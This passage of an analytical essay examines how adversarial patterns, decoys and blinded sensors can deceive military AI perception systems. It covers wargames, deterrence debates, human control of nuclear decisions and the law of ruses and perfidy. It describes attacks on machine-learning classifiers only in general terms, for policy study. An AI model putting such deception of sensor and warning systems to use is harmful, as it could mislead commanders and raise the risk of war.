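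The discussions dealt more directly with deceived perception. Players in the first group wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and other sensors to the region, but realised that Purple's automated warning systems might mistake this for preparation for war. They thought the risk was modest, because a model trained on past events would have had many examples of surveillance flights and very few of wars. The same training could make the model slow to detect a real attack. Players who did not know Purple's capabilities relied more on diplomacy, so uncertainty about a machine does not always make people more aggressive.

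In the third round, Purple attacked Green's intelligence satellites and early-warning radars with conventional weapons. Players could also choose to attack Purple's sensors. In this game too, the threat to sensors was physical destruction, not deception. CSIS concludes that states must avoid blinding an opponent so thoroughly that they trigger a "dead hand", a system that launches nuclear weapons automatically.

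The Atlantic Council's workshop came closer to the war in Ukraine. Kunertova reports that policy experts and scholars met in Washington to discuss a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region by a mass of AI-enabled drones. The report does not say how many took part. The participants ranked seven possible responses by how escalatory they seemed, from least to most. Diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming, came first, followed by conventional strikes, cyberattacks and weapons such as lasers. Participants considered economic sanctions too slow for an immediate response. They considered using a nuclear explosion to disable the drones' electronics the least likely and most escalatory response.

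The participants thought that the target, the damage and the casualties would matter more than whether the attacker used AI. Kunertova concludes from this that military AI is not escalatory in itself, though its speed and opacity can increase the risk of inadvertent escalation. But the participants gave opinions about a scenario instead of playing against an opponent, so their answers are evidence of what experts expect, not of how leaders would behave. The participants and other experts interviewed for the report named blinding the sensors of surveillance aircraft and satellites as one of the most likely attacks on military AI, but the workshop did not test such an attack.

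Another RAND project dealt more directly with machine perception. For *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game to include combat vehicles that used AI to help perceive their surroundings. The game represented this ability through rules and statistics, so it could not show whether a real image would deceive a real model. It also covered small battles, not government decisions.

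Several recent games have tested language models as decision-makers. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared simulated players with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From? We Don't Know. We Should Find Out.*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players control two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. These games examine what a machine decides from a description of the crisis, without testing whether the description is true.

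Researchers could adapt the CSIS design to fill this gap. Every player would receive the same alarm, but only some would learn that an opponent had recently deceived the sensor. The alarm would be false in some games and real in others, so researchers could measure how often players respond to false alarms and how often they dismiss real attacks.

### Whether deception makes war more likely

In *How Adversarial Attacks Could Destabilize Military AI Systems* (IEEE Spectrum, 2020), philosopher David Danks argues that deceived AI could make the world less stable. Armies want to use AI in areas that are too dangerous for their soldiers, which are also where the enemy has the most control over what a camera sees. Danks thinks people can correct most of the resulting errors, because a pattern that fools software rarely fools a person.

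This protection fails when nobody looks at the images. Surveillance systems collect far more data than people can review, and some process images on the sensor and may not keep the originals. The software's errors then become part of what commanders believe. Software may therefore have shaped the information behind a decision about whether to use nuclear weapons, even if only people are allowed to make that decision.

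Danks answers the objection that spies and armies have always deceived each other by arguing that machines make errors no intelligence officer would make, such as mistaking a turtle for a rifle. Such errors are harder to anticipate. However, the turtle error came from a computed pattern, and such patterns have mostly worked less well outdoors. His argument is stronger for simple disguises and blinded sensors, which do not rely on a precise pattern that distance or weather could disrupt.

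The opposite argument concerns second-strike forces, which are nuclear weapons meant to survive an attack and retaliate, such as missiles on submarines and trucks. If each side is confident that its own forces would survive, neither has much reason to strike first. SIPRI warns that AI could weaken this confidence by helping one side find the other's weapons. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn had earlier warned in a RAND paper (2018) that the nuclear balance relies on conditions that may not hold.

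In the 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, Geist argues that AI will not make the battlefield transparent. In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book, Lin (2025) explains why. Sensors and sources can be wrong, or an enemy may have deceived them. Deciding which data to ignore requires a theory of where the errors are, and the data cannot fully supply that theory because they may be wrong too.

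The second reason applies even if all the data are accurate. A set of observations is usually consistent with many possible situations. If satellite pictures show 20 vehicles, each of which could be a missile launcher or a decoy, there are about a million possible combinations. With 40 vehicles there are about a trillion. More data can rule out some combinations, but combining the data takes more computation. Geist argues that the computation required can grow faster than the available computing power, and an answer that arrives after the launchers have moved is useless.

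Lin accepts the argument but notes that it concerns the worst case. Ordinary cases may be much easier, and a commander may need only an approximate answer. A better computer could therefore still be very useful for finding launchers, even if no computer could be guaranteed to find them all.

An attacker planning to disarm a nuclear power needs to be nearly certain of success. Suppose the opponent has 50 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The attacker would have only an 8 percent chance of finding all 50, and on average 2.5 would survive to retaliate. If disguises and decoys lower the chance of finding each launcher to 80 percent, about 10 would survive, and the chance of finding all 50 would be about one in 70,000.

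Lin also considers it absurd to expect a state to leave its forces exposed while an opponent builds better sensors. The state knows its own launchers, can test disguises on them, and can use AI to design better disguises. The attacker must plan without knowing what it will face. By this reasoning, the tyres placed on Russia's strategic bombers may have helped protect part of its nuclear forces, but Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so the case does not test nuclear deterrence.

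Deception can discourage a first strike only if the potential attacker suspects that its sensors might be wrong. An attacker that is confident it has counted 50 launchers, when 20 of them are decoys, may strike anyway. The state with the launchers can also be overconfident. If all its launchers use the same disguise, an attacker that learns to recognise it may find them all at once, much as Van Etten's detector found the patches it had trained on.

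The effect of deception depends heavily on what it conceals and which sensors it affects. Hiding a retaliatory missile from an opponent's targeting system can reduce the pressure to strike first, while deceiving the opponent's early-warning system can increase it. The same technical ability might serve either purpose, and the opponent may not know which one a state intends.

Horowitz doubts that surveillance alone could threaten most second-strike forces. An attacker would have to track mobile launchers across a large country, send their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved. Finding submarines would require huge numbers of sensors, better batteries and ways to communicate under water. Horowitz accepts that progress faster than experts expect could change this.

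Horowitz is more concerned about mismatches between how well AI works and how well people think it works. At first, users may trust a new system too much and stop checking it. After some accidents, they may trust it too little even though it has improved. With experience, their expectations should eventually match its performance. In the earlier example, a government that does not know its false-alarm rate has risen trusts its system too much, while one that ignores a reliable system because of an old deception trusts it too little.

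Research on other automated systems supports the first part of this account. In experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events that the aid failed to report and followed its wrong advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In 2003, misplaced confidence in the Patriot missile system's identification of aircraft contributed to attacks on friendly aircraft. There is less evidence that the later stages follow in order. An opponent that keeps changing its disguises could keep users' expectations out of date.

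Horowitz expects states that are confident in their second-strike forces to take fewer risks with AI. North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be more tempted to automate because its forces are more vulnerable. If so, deception that protects those forces could reduce the temptation. Horowitz acknowledges that only future evidence can test his prediction.

*Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) takes a position between the two sides. Better information can help states judge each other's strength and intentions, but opaque software makes those judgements harder, so Lonergan expects no single effect on deterrence. That is probably the safest reading, since most of the arguments concern different uses of AI.

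### Testing, human control and agreements

Developers can reduce the risk by testing systems against adaptive opponents, as some laboratory researchers already do, although a system that passes may still be fooled by a new disguise. Horowitz expects militaries to test critical systems strictly because they want them to work, and says that doubts about validating AI are already a major obstacle to the US military adopting it.

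Tests should also include the people who act on the software's reports. A test of the software alone can measure how often it mistakes a civilian truck for a military one, but not whether a commander would question the report. In 2020 RAND recommended evaluating whether new systems, and new ways of using them, could cause escalation. In March 2026 Kunertova still urged NATO to agree on what counts as an escalation threshold and to diversify its early-warning systems.

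A second warning system helps if the same deception does not affect it. Suppose that deception leaves an alarm from the first system with a 9 percent chance of being correct, while an independent second system still detects 95 percent of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The chance of an attack rises to 90 percent if the second system also raises an alarm and falls to about 0.5 percent if it does not. SIPRI suggests training people to make such comparisons and to challenge the software's recommendations.

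By June 2025, according to SIPRI, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly said that they would keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The leaders of the United States and China had agreed on this principle in November 2024. In spring 2026, Horowitz listed the United States, China, France and Britain as having made such commitments. Other states cannot easily check whether military software follows these policy statements.

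Human control also addresses only part of the problem Danks describes, because a president can make the final decision and still rely on a false picture of the battlefield. The protection this gives depends on how much time the president has and how many others must agree. Russia and the United States keep some missiles ready to launch within minutes, which leaves little time to investigate an alarm. SIPRI suggests requiring several people to authorise each critical step, but they may all make the same mistake if they rely on false output from the same system.

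Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the United States and the Soviet Union tried to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies. Countries would share information about how they deploy military systems that use machine learning. In spring 2026 this was still a proposal. Sixty countries had endorsed a broader, legally non-binding political declaration on responsible military use of AI.

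An incidents agreement would be more useful against accidents than against deliberate deception. If an autonomous aircraft strayed across a border because its camera had failed, its owner could explain this to head off retaliation. A state would have no such reason to reveal a disguise that protected its forces. A state that had secretly interfered with a warning satellite would deny it, so a denial over a hotline would not prove much. Advance notice of exercises seems more promising, because the other side would know the reason for unusual images before having to interpret them.

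### Ruses and perfidy

International law permits most deception on the battlefield. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, allows ruses of war, including camouflage and decoys. It prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an opponent by perfidy. Perfidy means leading opponents to believe that the law protects them or requires them to protect others, with the intent to betray that belief. Pretending to surrender or to be a civilian can be perfidy.

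Stripes on a military truck are therefore a ruse, even if they completely confuse a drone's software. A military truck painted to look civilian is a harder case. If soldiers use the disguise to approach and kill an enemy, it is perfidy. If they use it only to drive fuel past a drone, it may fall outside Article 37, which covers deception used to kill, injure or capture an opponent. That use can still endanger civilian drivers and may break other rules, but it is less clearly a war crime than Leviev's comment suggests.

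Software complicates the definition of perfidy. Suppose a pattern makes a drone label a tank as an ambulance, although any person looking at the picture would see a tank. It is debatable whether this invites an opponent's confidence, since no person believes the tank is protected. The answer might differ if the drone's operators had programmed it to spare ambulances and relied on its labels.

The law is also unclear when a disguise causes a weapon to hit something else. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* compares this with hacking. If a hacker takes control of a weapon and fires it, the hacker is the attacker and must obey the rules on attacks. When a pattern only makes the weapon misclassify an object for a moment, it is harder to say who controls the weapon. If the person who made the pattern counts as the attacker, they must consider whether the weapon might hit civilians. Otherwise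 that duty may rest only with the side that launched the weapon, which may not know about the deception.
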